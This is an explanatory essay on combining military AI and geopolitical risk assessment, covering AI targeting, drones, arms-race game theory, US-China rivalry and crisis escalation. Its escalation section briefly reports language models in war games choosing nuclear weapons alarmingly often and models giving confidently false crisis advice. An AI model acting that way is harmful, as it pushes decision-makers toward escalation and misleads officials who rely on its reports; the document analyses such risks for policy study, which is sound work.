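# Assessing Military AI and Geopolitical Risk Together

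## What would a single assessment have to combine?

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces for weapons, targeting, intelligence, planning, cyber operations or logistics. Geopolitical risk is the chance and likely harm of wars, crises and ruptures between states. The two are linked because states compete over AI in several ways at once: they build it into their forces, try to use it to grow their economies, and withhold chips and software from rivals to slow them down or win concessions. Most governments handle these matters in different ministries and keep civil AI policy (the rules and institutions that govern AI outside defence and national security) separate from all of them. A combined assessment would estimate how these forms of competition together affect the risk of war.

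### What military AI covers

The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper by a Harvard study group, defines AI broadly, as any software or machine that does work that normally takes human intelligence, such as perceiving, learning, reasoning and deciding. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) sort the military uses, many of which involve no weapon, into six groups: command and control, intelligence, autonomy in vehicles and networks, logistics, training, and office work such as recruitment and finance.

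Targeting draws the most attention. The Maven Smart System, which the American firm Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, merges data and intelligence from many sources and speeds up the choice of targets. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that its users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said the system helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of their 2026 campaign against Iran, or about 340 a day. Those figures show speed and scale, but not whether the strikes hit the right people. Shabibi (2026) found no evidence in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven's AI targeting had reduced harm or improved accuracy. A rise in deaths does not by itself prove that the software chose badly, since a force that strikes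 more often will kill more civilians at the same error rate.

A second use is steering drones. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) describes how Russia and Ukraine have both fielded drones that recognise targets, navigate and guide themselves to the point of impact. Such a drone can finish its flight after the enemy has cut its radio link. Pilots still fly most drones in that war, and neither side yet has large numbers of machines that pick their own targets.

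The third use, planning and supply, is the oldest. In the 1990s the American military scheduled the transport of troops and supplies with a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which the Belfer Center paper counts as the military's first significant use of AI. Newer tools route supply convoys or predict when equipment will break down, and armed forces often adapt them from civilian products. Stanley thinks the Pentagon is good at tactical uses of AI but poor at connecting its supply chains for a war that lasts 90 or 180 days.

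What counts as military AI varies by country. Some states use their armed forces for policing, border control and disaster relief, while others confine them to fighting wars, so the same border surveillance drone may count as military AI in one country and civil AI in its neighbour.

### Why AI is not a type of weapon

Economists class AI with electricity and the computer as a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses across the whole economy and the military. In *Engines of Power*, the political scientists Ding and Dafoe (2021) take three characteristics of such a technology from the economics literature. It keeps improving over a long period. It has many different uses in many industries, unlike a screw, which every industry uses but only to fasten things. And most of its benefit comes from changes in the technologies around it. For example, factories gained little when their owners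 replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor, but gained a lot later, when the owners rebuilt them so that each machine had its own motor.

Dual-use technology, which serves civil and military ends without much change, includes every general-purpose technology and many narrower ones. Aircraft engines, for example, power both airliners and bombers but do only a few jobs.

Electricity changed war through radio, searchlights, submarine propulsion and the aiming of naval guns, and by making the factories that supplied armies more productive. Nobody could have measured its military effect by counting electric weapons. Similarly, an analyst who treats AI as a type of weapon will count autonomous drones but overlook supply software and the factories that build the drones. Ding and Dafoe complained in 2021 that scholars of war rarely discussed this industrial effect.

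Armed forces also depend on civilian industry for compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said compute was among the department's biggest problems because it cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund government-owned centres under a programme called AI Arsenal, but these would still need chips from the companies that supply everyone else.

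### Racing, escalation and economic competition

In an arms race, rival states build up military capability in response to one another. Britain and Germany did so with battleships between 1897 and 1914, and Ukraine and Russia are doing so now with battlefield software. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, predicts a "war of operating systems" within three to five years if the fighting continues (AsiaOne, *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, 2026). Scholars disagree on whether arms races make war more likely.

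One common explanation of arms races is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival feel less safe and respond in kind. Suppose two neighbouring states want only safety, and one buys AI-guided interceptors to protect its cities. The other can no longer count on its missiles getting through, so it orders more of them, and the first state then buys more interceptors. Other races can look much the same from outside but begin because one state means to take something from another, and restraint by the defender will not end them.

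Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by changing what it expects to gain or lose. A state can threaten to retaliate, or it can convince the attacker that an attack would probably fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares denial to fitting a car with a camera and an anti-theft device and leaving nothing valuable on the seat, so that a thief tries another car. The interceptors in the example above are deterrence by denial for the state that buys them, but a threat to its neighbour.

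Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and it is inadvertent when nobody intended it. For example, a fighter jet intercepting a foreign patrol aircraft could fly too close and hit it, and both governments could respond by sending warships. Such accidents get a lot of attention, perhaps too much. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, an essay from MIT's Center for International Studies, grants that incidents can escalate a crisis but finds that few wars have broken out without a decision by political leaders. Small Wars Journal's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), written by RAND researchers, likewise attributes much of the pressure to escalate to the stakes, since a side that fears the consequences of losing has a strong reason to use more force. An assessment that looked only for accidents would therefore miss the deliberate decisions that have more often led to war.

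Economic competition covers both the contest for wealth and markets and the use of economic ties as a weapon. In AI, the standard example of the second is the American limits on sales of advanced chips and chip-making machinery to China. Geoeconomic power is the ability to win concessions by threatening to cut off such ties. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, point out that such a threat works only as long as the target cannot buy or build a close substitute.

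### Who studies what

Different people study these subjects, and some acknowledge the division. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, who study economic coercion, write that they are "leaving aside the important and connected military issues". Economists have somewhat neglected even the economic half of the subject. Albert Hirschman wrote the founding book on trade as an instrument of power, published in 1945, for economists. They cited it at first but then largely forgot it, and from the 1970s most citations came from political science and other fields.

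The pattern of neglect was reversed for general-purpose technology, which economists wrote about more than political scientists did. When Ding and Dafoe searched the journal archive JSTOR in April 2020, they found 365 articles that used the phrase, including 262 in economics and 33 in political science and international relations combined. The count is old and misses political scientists who wrote about the same idea in other words. Still, vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain a gap of eight to one.

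Work on AI itself has split along another line. In March 2024 the British defence and foreign ministries commissioned RAND Europe, a policy research institute, to study the strategic effects of military AI. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024) says they did so because much earlier research had dealt either with the tactical level, meaning what happens on the battlefield, or with non-military topics such as AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing unintended harm. The study assumed this rather than measuring it. One of its main findings was deep uncertainty about the effects of AI. In the technical sense, deep uncertainty exists when analysts cannot agree on the model or on the probabilities to put into it.

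There are good reasons for this division of labour. Clayton and colleagues leave out the military, which makes their model simple enough to solve and precise enough to test. But the division becomes a problem when one policy falls into several fields at once, as the American chip controls do. An economist of coercion asks whether China can find other suppliers. A student of arms races asks how far the controls hold back Chinese forces, and whether they provoke China into spending more. A specialist in crises asks whether a government that expects to fall behind becomes more willing to fight now. Each answer depends on the other two, and no field is responsible for combining them.

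### Lists, models and estimates

Proposals for assessing military AI and geopolitical risk together are usually called "frameworks", a word that covers at least three different products. Suppose a minister deciding whether to tighten chip controls asks for one.

The minister may get a list of risks. Persi Paoli and colleagues provide a careful one, which groups challenges as technological, security or legal. The security challenges include unintended escalation, an AI arms race, the spread of the technology to armed groups, and disinformation. The minister can use such a list to check that the staff haven't forgotten anything obvious, but it doesn't help the minister decide which risk deserves the money or find out whether two entries describe the same danger.

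A causal model describes what causes what. Clayton and colleagues want models because they think the older concepts of power are too vague to use for measuring power, designing a policy, or working out what would have happened under a different one. The minister can use a model to learn the direction of an effect. For example, if China can make its own machines, tighter controls will achieve less. Estimating how probable any outcome is also requires data. A model covers only what its builders include, so one without armed forces cannot be used to anticipate a military response.

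The last possibility is a forecast or estimate, such as the probability of war between the United States and China before 2035. The minister can compare that probability with those of other dangers and see whether it rises over time. But the probability alone doesn't show whether tighter controls would raise or lower the risk. Under deep uncertainty, two competent teams may also produce very different numbers, with no agreed way to choose between them.

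### Four tests for a combined assessment

Four tests help to judge any such assessment. The simplest is whether it gives substantial attention to each of racing, escalation and economic competition.

The assessment should also explain how these dynamics affect one another, because a separate chapter on each does not make a combined assessment. At a minimum, it should say which way each effect runs, such as whether chip controls speed up or slow down racing, and why.

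A single assessment must also avoid counting one cause twice. A common driver is a single factor that raises several risks at once, and the spread of AI capability is an obvious candidate. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a dangerous arms race at 10 per cent and the chance of a dangerous crisis at 10 per cent. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent, and the chance of both is 1 per cent. If both would follow from the same breakthrough, and only from it, the chance of at least one and the chance of both are each 10 per cent. An analyst who ignores the common driver therefore nearly doubles the estimated chance of at least one and understates the chance of both tenfold, which is probably the worse mistake.

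Finally, the assessment must make claims that evidence could show to be wrong. Investigators can check the claim that AI targeting reduces civilian deaths per strike against the record of strikes, but "AI may destabilise relations between great powers" is compatible with anything that happens.

Caldara and Iacoviello's well-known index, from *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (2022), shows how the tests work in practice. They define geopolitical risk more widely than the definition above, as the threat, realisation and escalation of adverse events tied to wars, terrorism and tensions between states. They admit that counting events that have already happened stretches the word "risk". Their index is the share of newspaper articles that match a set of search terms in eight categories. It does very well on exposure to evidence. Caldara and Iacoviello audited a sample of 7,000 articles, compared the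 index with a manual scoring of 44,000 front pages of the *New York Times*, and found that investment and employment in the United States fall after the index jumps.

Unsurprisingly, the index does worse on the other tests, because Caldara and Iacoviello built it to study investment, not to advise on AI. Its largest category since 1900 is military build-up, with 23.5 per cent of the matching articles. An article enters this category if it contains both a military word, such as "troops" or "missile", and a build-up word, and the build-up words include "sanction", "embargo" and "blockade". An army mobilising on a border and sanctions over a missile programme therefore count alike, while a trade embargo counts here only if the article also contains a military word. A single crisis can produce articles in several categories, but the index has no term for the effect of one category on another.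 Caldara and Iacoviello publish separate series for threats and acts, but build-ups and sanctions both fall under threats, so an official who sees that series jump still has to read the newspapers to find out which caused it.

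## What do models of an AI race predict?

Economists and political scientists often model AI competition as a race in which rivals try to reach a powerful technology first, and each can go faster by taking less care. That technology is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Most of the models predict that rivalry makes states less careful than they would be alone. They disagree about whether fear of a disaster would slow the race. Much of that disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether a state that holds back makes the disaster less likely.

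### The prisoner's dilemma and the rivalry payoff

Suppose two states can each develop AI carefully or race. The invented numbers below show how much a state values each outcome.

| The state's choice | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Racing raises a state's score from 3 to 4 if its rival is careful, and from 1 to 2 if its rival races. Each state therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both score 2 when they could have scored 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

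The table leaves out accidents. Suppose that if either state races, the risk of an accident lowers each state's expected payoff by 2 points, and that a second racer adds no further risk. Racing against a careful rival now yields 2, less than the 3 from being careful. But against a rival that races, racing yields 0 and being careful yields −1. Each state will be careful if it trusts the other to be, and will race if it doesn't. Suppose instead that a second racer doubles the expected loss to 4. Racing against a racer then yields −2, so being careful is better whatever the rival does. The three versions differ only in their assumptions about accidents.

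Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, also describe the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma, but they start from rivalry. A state's security is its own capability minus a coefficient times its rival's:

U = m(own) − ψ × m(rival)

The coefficient ψ measures how much a rival's strength harms a state. The model assumes that work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, slows the growth of capability. It predicts that both states will cut alignment to the lowest workable level.

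The formula alone doesn't guarantee a dilemma. Suppose each state can raise its capability from 10 to 12 by neglecting alignment. That adds 2 to its security whatever the value of ψ, so even a state indifferent to its rival's strength would do it. If both do it and ψ is 0.5, each state's security rises from 5 to 6, so there is no dilemma. Both lose only if ψ is above 1 (at 1.5, security falls from −5 to −6) or if neglecting alignment does harm of its own. Catalini and colleagues discuss that harm elsewhere in the paper but leave it out of this formula.

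### How teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes disaster in the teams' payoffs and lets each team choose how much risk to take. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At full enmity (e = 1), a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

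The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. On the other side, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the two effects balance:

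se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the safety level is a half and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Halving the enmity makes both teams completely safe. With five teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. It falls as μ rises, because skill then counts for more and a team gains little by reducing safety.

Teams that know more may behave more dangerously. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low. When every team knows every capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, so a close race is the most dangerous kind. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

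| What each team knows | Full enmity, μ = 2 | Half enmity, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both columns. But if teams already know their own capability, learning about the rival's increases the danger in the first column and reduces it in the second. Armstrong and colleagues point this out, although in their abstract they say more simply that information increases the danger.

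In this model the team with the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead make the chance of winning depend on the size of the lead and on "decisiveness". A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and 98 per cent when it is 20. Rivals who know each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut corners, or that they are close and cut corners to win. The paper finds that the second effect dominates, making public knowledge of capabilities more dangerous than private knowledge, only when decisiveness is high enough for a small lead to settle the race.

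The Manhattan Project shows how uncertainty about a rival's progress can drive a race. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. An agreement between governments to inspect each other's AI programmes might slow a race or speed it up, and nobody knows how decisive a small lead in AI would be. Governments may also disagree about who is ahead. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that the gap between the United States and China could grow on one measure of capability and shrink on a similar one.

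*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the race over several periods. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait until it understands it better, and the state that is behind may catch up. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't take the risk of deploying early, and the danger is greatest when the two states are level. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it will deploy something risky to get ahead, and the danger falls once it has caught up. This complicates the advice that a country should simply keep its lead, because a lead over a hostile and capable rival may push that rival to take more risks.

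Safety research can also backfire in these models. When states are holding back from the riskiest versions of a technology, making those versions somewhat safer may tempt states to deploy them. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements lower the risk.

### Why the cost of disaster can drop out

It seems natural that a large enough danger would stop the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't, and begins with nuclear deterrence, where the intuition does hold. A state planning a first strike pays a cost I. With probability π the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal and brings a gain of V. Otherwise the enemy retaliates, at a cost of D. Waiting leaves the state where it is, at a value of 0. The strike pays only if the prize exceeds

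V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With I = 10, D = 1,000 and an even chance of success, the prize has to exceed 1,020. If D is 2,000, the prize has to exceed 2,020. Deterrence works because a more destructive war requires a larger prize to justify starting it.

In the AGI race, the state that waits suffers the disaster too. Here π is the chance that the AGI is safe, V is its value, and S is the share of that value that goes to the loser. The expected payoffs are:

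Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term containing D is the same in both lines, so it cancels when Tan compares them. Leading is better than following whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π). With the same numbers and nothing for the loser, that threshold is 20, whether the disaster costs a thousand or a million. But if it costs a thousand, deploying has a positive expected value only when V is above 1,020. Tan calls the range between 20 and 1,020 the "suicide region". If V is 100, for example, the leader expects to lose 460 and the follower 500, so both would rather lead.

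A larger D widens this region without slowing either state down. Tan therefore expects a limited AI disaster to end the race only if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for instance by sharing the prize. The shares would have to be nearly equal. With these numbers, the leader waits as long as would be best for the two states together only if the loser receives at least 49.5 per cent of the value.

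All this depends on what happens when a state holds back. In Tan's model, if the follower holds back, its rival deploys at that moment with the same level of safety, so restraint achieves nothing. But Tan also assumes that the probability that AGI is safe, π, rises with research time τ according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the rate of learning. If λ is 0.1 a year, AGI has about an even chance of being safe after seven years of research and a 75 per cent chance after fourteen. A state whose restraint gave the world a few more years of research would therefore lower its own risk too.

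Suppose the rival takes its time when nobody is close behind, and the chance of safe AGI rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The follower then expects to lose 400, while the leader would still lose 460, so following is better. The prize needed to make leading worthwhile rises from 20 to 220 and depends on D again. This case is plausible because the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model takes more care the further ahead it is. Tan considers unequal safety only where it makes things worse: a state that thinks itself safer than its rival has an extra reason to deploy first, which grows stronger as D increases. By the same algebra, a state that trusted its rival's engineers more than its own would have a reason to wait.

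Tan contrasts the model with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint can last if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. States in the RAND study choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's model starts with the race under way. The suicide region is therefore best read as a description of the final stage of a race, which leaves open whether states have to reach that stage.

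### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead two states to a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, each state chooses once between racing and pausing. The winner has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and none if it paused. A safe win is worth 1, and the cost of catastrophe, C, is measured against that value. If there is no catastrophe, the loser receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. Uncertainty about the technology, σ, gives the weaker state a better chance of winning.

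A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if C is at least

(W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × q − 1

where s is the safety level of a racer (0.85) and q is the rival's chance of winning when both behave alike. A second formula gives the higher cost at which a state pauses even though its rival is racing. For two equally capable states the thresholds are:

| Conditions | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
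|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, each state pauses only if it expects the other to pause. A government could therefore think a catastrophe is eight times as bad as a safe win is good and still race because it doesn't trust its rival to pause. More uncertainty and a smaller prize both make a pause easier.

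It is harder to get both states to pause when they are unequal. If the winner takes all, σ is 0.1 and the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning, the leader would pause whenever the cost exceeded 1.4, even if its rival raced. The laggard would join it only if the cost exceeded 3.6. Between those figures, the laggard would race to overtake the paused leader.

Roussel and colleagues reach a different answer from Tan partly because, in their model, one state's pause lowers the risk of catastrophe even if its rival races. In the first row of the table, the state that pauses still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and if it wins there is no catastrophe. Its pause therefore cuts the overall risk from 15 per cent to about 12, a small reduction that is worthwhile when C is large enough.

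The result holds only if both governments believe that C is high and, in the middle range, each also trusts the other or can check on it. The model has only two states, each of which acts as a single person would, and they decide once. The word "moratorium" is misleading because, when both states pause in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence in complete safety and collects the full prize, so delay has no downside. A real ban would leave both without the prize. Whether they would accept that depends on how much they value the present world compared with victory, and the model does not include this comparison.

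Roussel and colleagues cite four things as evidence that governments are coming to see C as higher: warnings from researchers, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, the founding of AI safety institutes, and a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity. These show growing concern, but a government can sign a declaration and still put C at 1. None of them shows how Chinese leaders compare a catastrophe with second place.

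### Are the United States and China racing?

The models assume a race, but many scholars object to the word "race". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology. They also accept that it could include an arms race in military applications, and Russia and Ukraine are already in one.

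The defence analyst Paul Scharre also objected in 2021 that AI, unlike the weapons in a classic arms race, took up only a small share of the American defence budget. This is a useful check on loose talk of an arms race, but a budget share is a poor measure of a general-purpose technology. It leaves out both the private money behind models that the armed forces later adopt and the software that officials count under ships or aircraft. It also doesn't show whether a state is spending in response to a rival.

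The evidence that states see the race to AGI as winner-take-all is mixed, even for the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that in 2024 a congressional commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and that President Trump insists America will stay ahead of China. But Washington has also repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which would be surprising if it expected the winner to take everything. For example, it allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

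They find even less sign of a race on the Chinese side. Beijing doesn't talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded the development of the atomic bomb. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Public behaviour is limited evidence, since a government with a secret programme would try to look relaxed.

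China seems to be pursuing several aims at once. The state has invested heavily in making its own chips, as Stafford and colleagues describe, and Rendall and colleagues cite reporting on its plan to lead the world in AI regulation. Roussel and colleagues report that the head of the technology company Alibaba has announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. That is a reason not to rule out a national strategy to build superintelligence, though one company's plan doesn't establish that there is one. Chips would serve all of these aims, so the state's spending on them doesn't show which it puts first.

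Tan treats the acceleration of American and Chinese AI in 2024 and 2025 as consistent with the suicide region, but it is equally consistent with companies investing because they expected to make money. Telling the two explanations apart would require evidence that a government knowingly accepted more danger because of its rival's actions. The public record suggests strong rivalry between the two countries, with much more talk of a race in Washington than in Beijing. That could change, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative of a race takes hold. Opponents of AI regulation in the United States already cite the fear of falling behind.

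### What the models leave out

Nearly all of these models leave out trade. In a race model, a state has a given capability and decides how careful to be. But China has built part of its capability with American chips, and American firms earn money by selling them. Washington can therefore slow China by restricting those sales, or profit by allowing them, without changing how carefully its own laboratories work. *The IAEA Solution* comes closest to including an exchange. It models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leadership are high, such a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

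The models include third states only as extra competitors, if at all. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Tan argues that the harm from a disaster still cancels out with more players, and Roussel and colleagues expect extra players to make a pause harder. But a country can matter a great deal without competing. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status could draw the United States and China into a war.

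These models also leave out war. The disaster in them is an accident with the technology, such as a misaligned AGI or an escaped pathogen. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a state might attack to stop its rival from completing a powerful technology, but they set that danger aside to study accidents. This omission can make the models misleading about overall risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a big lead makes disaster less likely because the leader can be careful and still win. But a big lead also gives the laggard a reason to attack while it can, if it expects to be at its rival's mercy.

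Historical studies don't establish how large that danger is. Early studies reviewed by Emery-Xu and colleagues found that rapid arming and war tended to occur together. Later ones found exceptions, including short bursts of arming and build-ups of nuclear weapons. These studies counted weapons of known types, so they may be a poor guide to a contest over a new technology.

Finally, the models leave out firms. They treat each country as a single decision-maker, although most of the leading AI developers are private companies. Tan argues that rivalry between the United States and China erodes safety, and cites as evidence OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to disband the team responsible for keeping future AGI safe. But OpenAI also competes with Google and Anthropic, and that rivalry could explain the decision just as well. If it does, a truce between the two countries would remove only part of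 the pressure to cut corners.

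## How could military AI make a crisis escalate?

The race models leave out war, so they can't show what happens when two armed forces that rely on AI confront each other. Political scientists have described several ways AI could push such a confrontation further than either government wanted. For most of them, there is also a reasonable argument that AI would help. Real crises offer little evidence so far, so researchers have run games in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, control imaginary countries. Some of the language models chose nuclear weapons alarmingly often. Those results depend heavily on the rules of the game, and they show more about the language models than about governments that might take their advice.

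### Less time to decide

AI shortens the time between detecting a target and striking it. If one side can strike sooner, the other has to decide sooner whether to move its forces, hide them or use them. Its leaders then have less time to check whether a warning is false or to call their counterparts, so they are more likely to act on a mistake. The Belfer Center paper similarly warns that relying too much on AI for decisions leaves less room for diplomacy.

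Leaders already have little time to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Gottemoeller (2021) explains that the United States and Russia keep land-based missiles on such high alert that either would launch its own as the other's began to detonate. A government that feared it could not react in time might hand the decision to a machine. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. However, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that all nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Even a state that keeps this promise can let AI shape the warnings and options that reach the person who decides.

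Faster analysis can also give leaders more time to decide. If software does in one minute an analysis that used to take an hour, a president who must answer an ultimatum by midnight gains 59 minutes to think. That gain disappears if the rival's forces are just as fast and the president fears an attack before midnight. Losing time is therefore most dangerous when striking first would bring a big advantage.

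### A balance of power that is hard to count

Spies and satellites can count missiles and aircraft, but AI is harder to count, and Rendall and colleagues add that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore each think they had a 70 per cent chance of winning a war. At least one would be mistaken, but neither would see much reason to back down. One may even enter the crisis unaware that the other has already broken into its military networks.

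*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, offers some replies to these fears. The political scientist Sarah Kreps agrees that uncertainty is the danger, and blames it for the repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962. But she thinks AGI could reduce uncertainty, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade before anyone orders one. Governments could also show one another their progress on AGI by letting others track their compute, audit their hardware and measure their data centres' energy use.

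Her argument depends on states revealing some indicators of progress, such as test results or the size of their training runs. She admits that a state that reveals these may lose out to one that hides them. Even full disclosure of compute would show only how large a model a country could train, not what its navy had connected the model to. AI could probably do more for inspectors looking for physical objects. For instance, software that compares satellite images could help them spot a missile launcher that an arms control agreement bans. Rendall and colleagues list this kind of monitoring among the ways AGI could promote cooperation.

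Uncertainty can also make governments more careful. James Fearon, another political scientist in the collection, points out that commanders who suspect an intruder in their own systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation. That doubt makes an attack less tempting, and if both sides have it, he expects it to be a mild force for peace. But a government that mistakenly believes its rival is weak will be more tempted to attack.

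### Fear for the survival of nuclear forces

A state deters a nuclear attack by being able to retaliate after suffering one, an ability strategists call a second-strike capability. This limits what even a much stronger country can do. An 80,000 Hours interview with the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani gives the example of Russia. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but the United States has limited influence on an issue if Russia cares about it enough, because Russia can always threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear war.

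Some people fear that AI could take this protection away. Lawfare reports that the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts superintelligent systems will find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Part of this worry predates AI. According to Gottemoeller, the US Navy has feared for decades that Moscow would learn to find and target American missile submarines.

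Fearon doubts that any AI could make such an attack reliable. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time, in thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together. As a made-up example, an attack that needed 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. The defender can also make the attack harder by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, randomly varying its missiles' paths, or keeping submarines in a large lake that enemy ships cannot enter. Even a perfect missile shield would not rule out retaliation, since the defender could smuggle a bomb across the border.

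AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* accepts that such an attack would be suicidal today but argues that a large lead in AI could change this. By the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leading country could then build what it needed for an attack faster than a weaker rival could build countermeasures. Fearon's essay partly answers this by arguing that even brilliant designs have to pass through factories and thousands of decisions by large organisations. The countermeasures look strong enough to protect a state that already has them, but a state still building them while its rival moves faster is less safe.

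A government can fear a first strike even if the strike would fail. The defence analyst Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do. Fearon considers a planned attack unlikely and worries more about a tense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. For example, one side might move its launchers out of their bases to protect them, and the other might take this as preparation to fire. Some countermeasures add to the danger. Missiles that need no contact after launch are safer from hackers, but nobody can correct a mistake once they are in flight.

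### Trusting machine advice too much

Officials in a crisis may accept an AI system's assessment because they have no time to check it. Kreps, despite her optimism, describes how staff could treat a model's confident but false statement as neutral truth and build later steps of the analysis on it. Rendall and colleagues add that models can inherit their designers' biases and that an adversary could manipulate the models. They also cite Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London. He thinks an AI programmed to assume that leaders act rationally might have made mistakes during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

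People misjudge crises too, sometimes out of fear or anger, and AI might be less prone to this. Kreps wants armed forces to test their systems early and prepare for known faults, as they do with aircraft. But aircraft fly every day, while nuclear powers have very rarely fought one another, so there is almost no evidence for testing a forecast of such a war. Fearon concludes that it would be very hard to tell whether an AI's forecasts were better than older ones or badly misleading. This is a problem for Kreps's own proposal, because leaders would have no good way to know whether a simulated rival behaved like the real one.

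### Accidents between automated systems

Automated systems could also trigger attacks by each other. Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat mistakes a rival's drone for an attacker and shoots it down, and the rival's defences automatically fire on the boat. Each machine has followed its instructions, but the two governments learn of an exchange of fire that neither ordered. The Belfer Center paper warns that autonomous weapons make this kind of unintended escalation possible. It also notes that some automated warning systems can pause an attack when they detect a danger to civilians.

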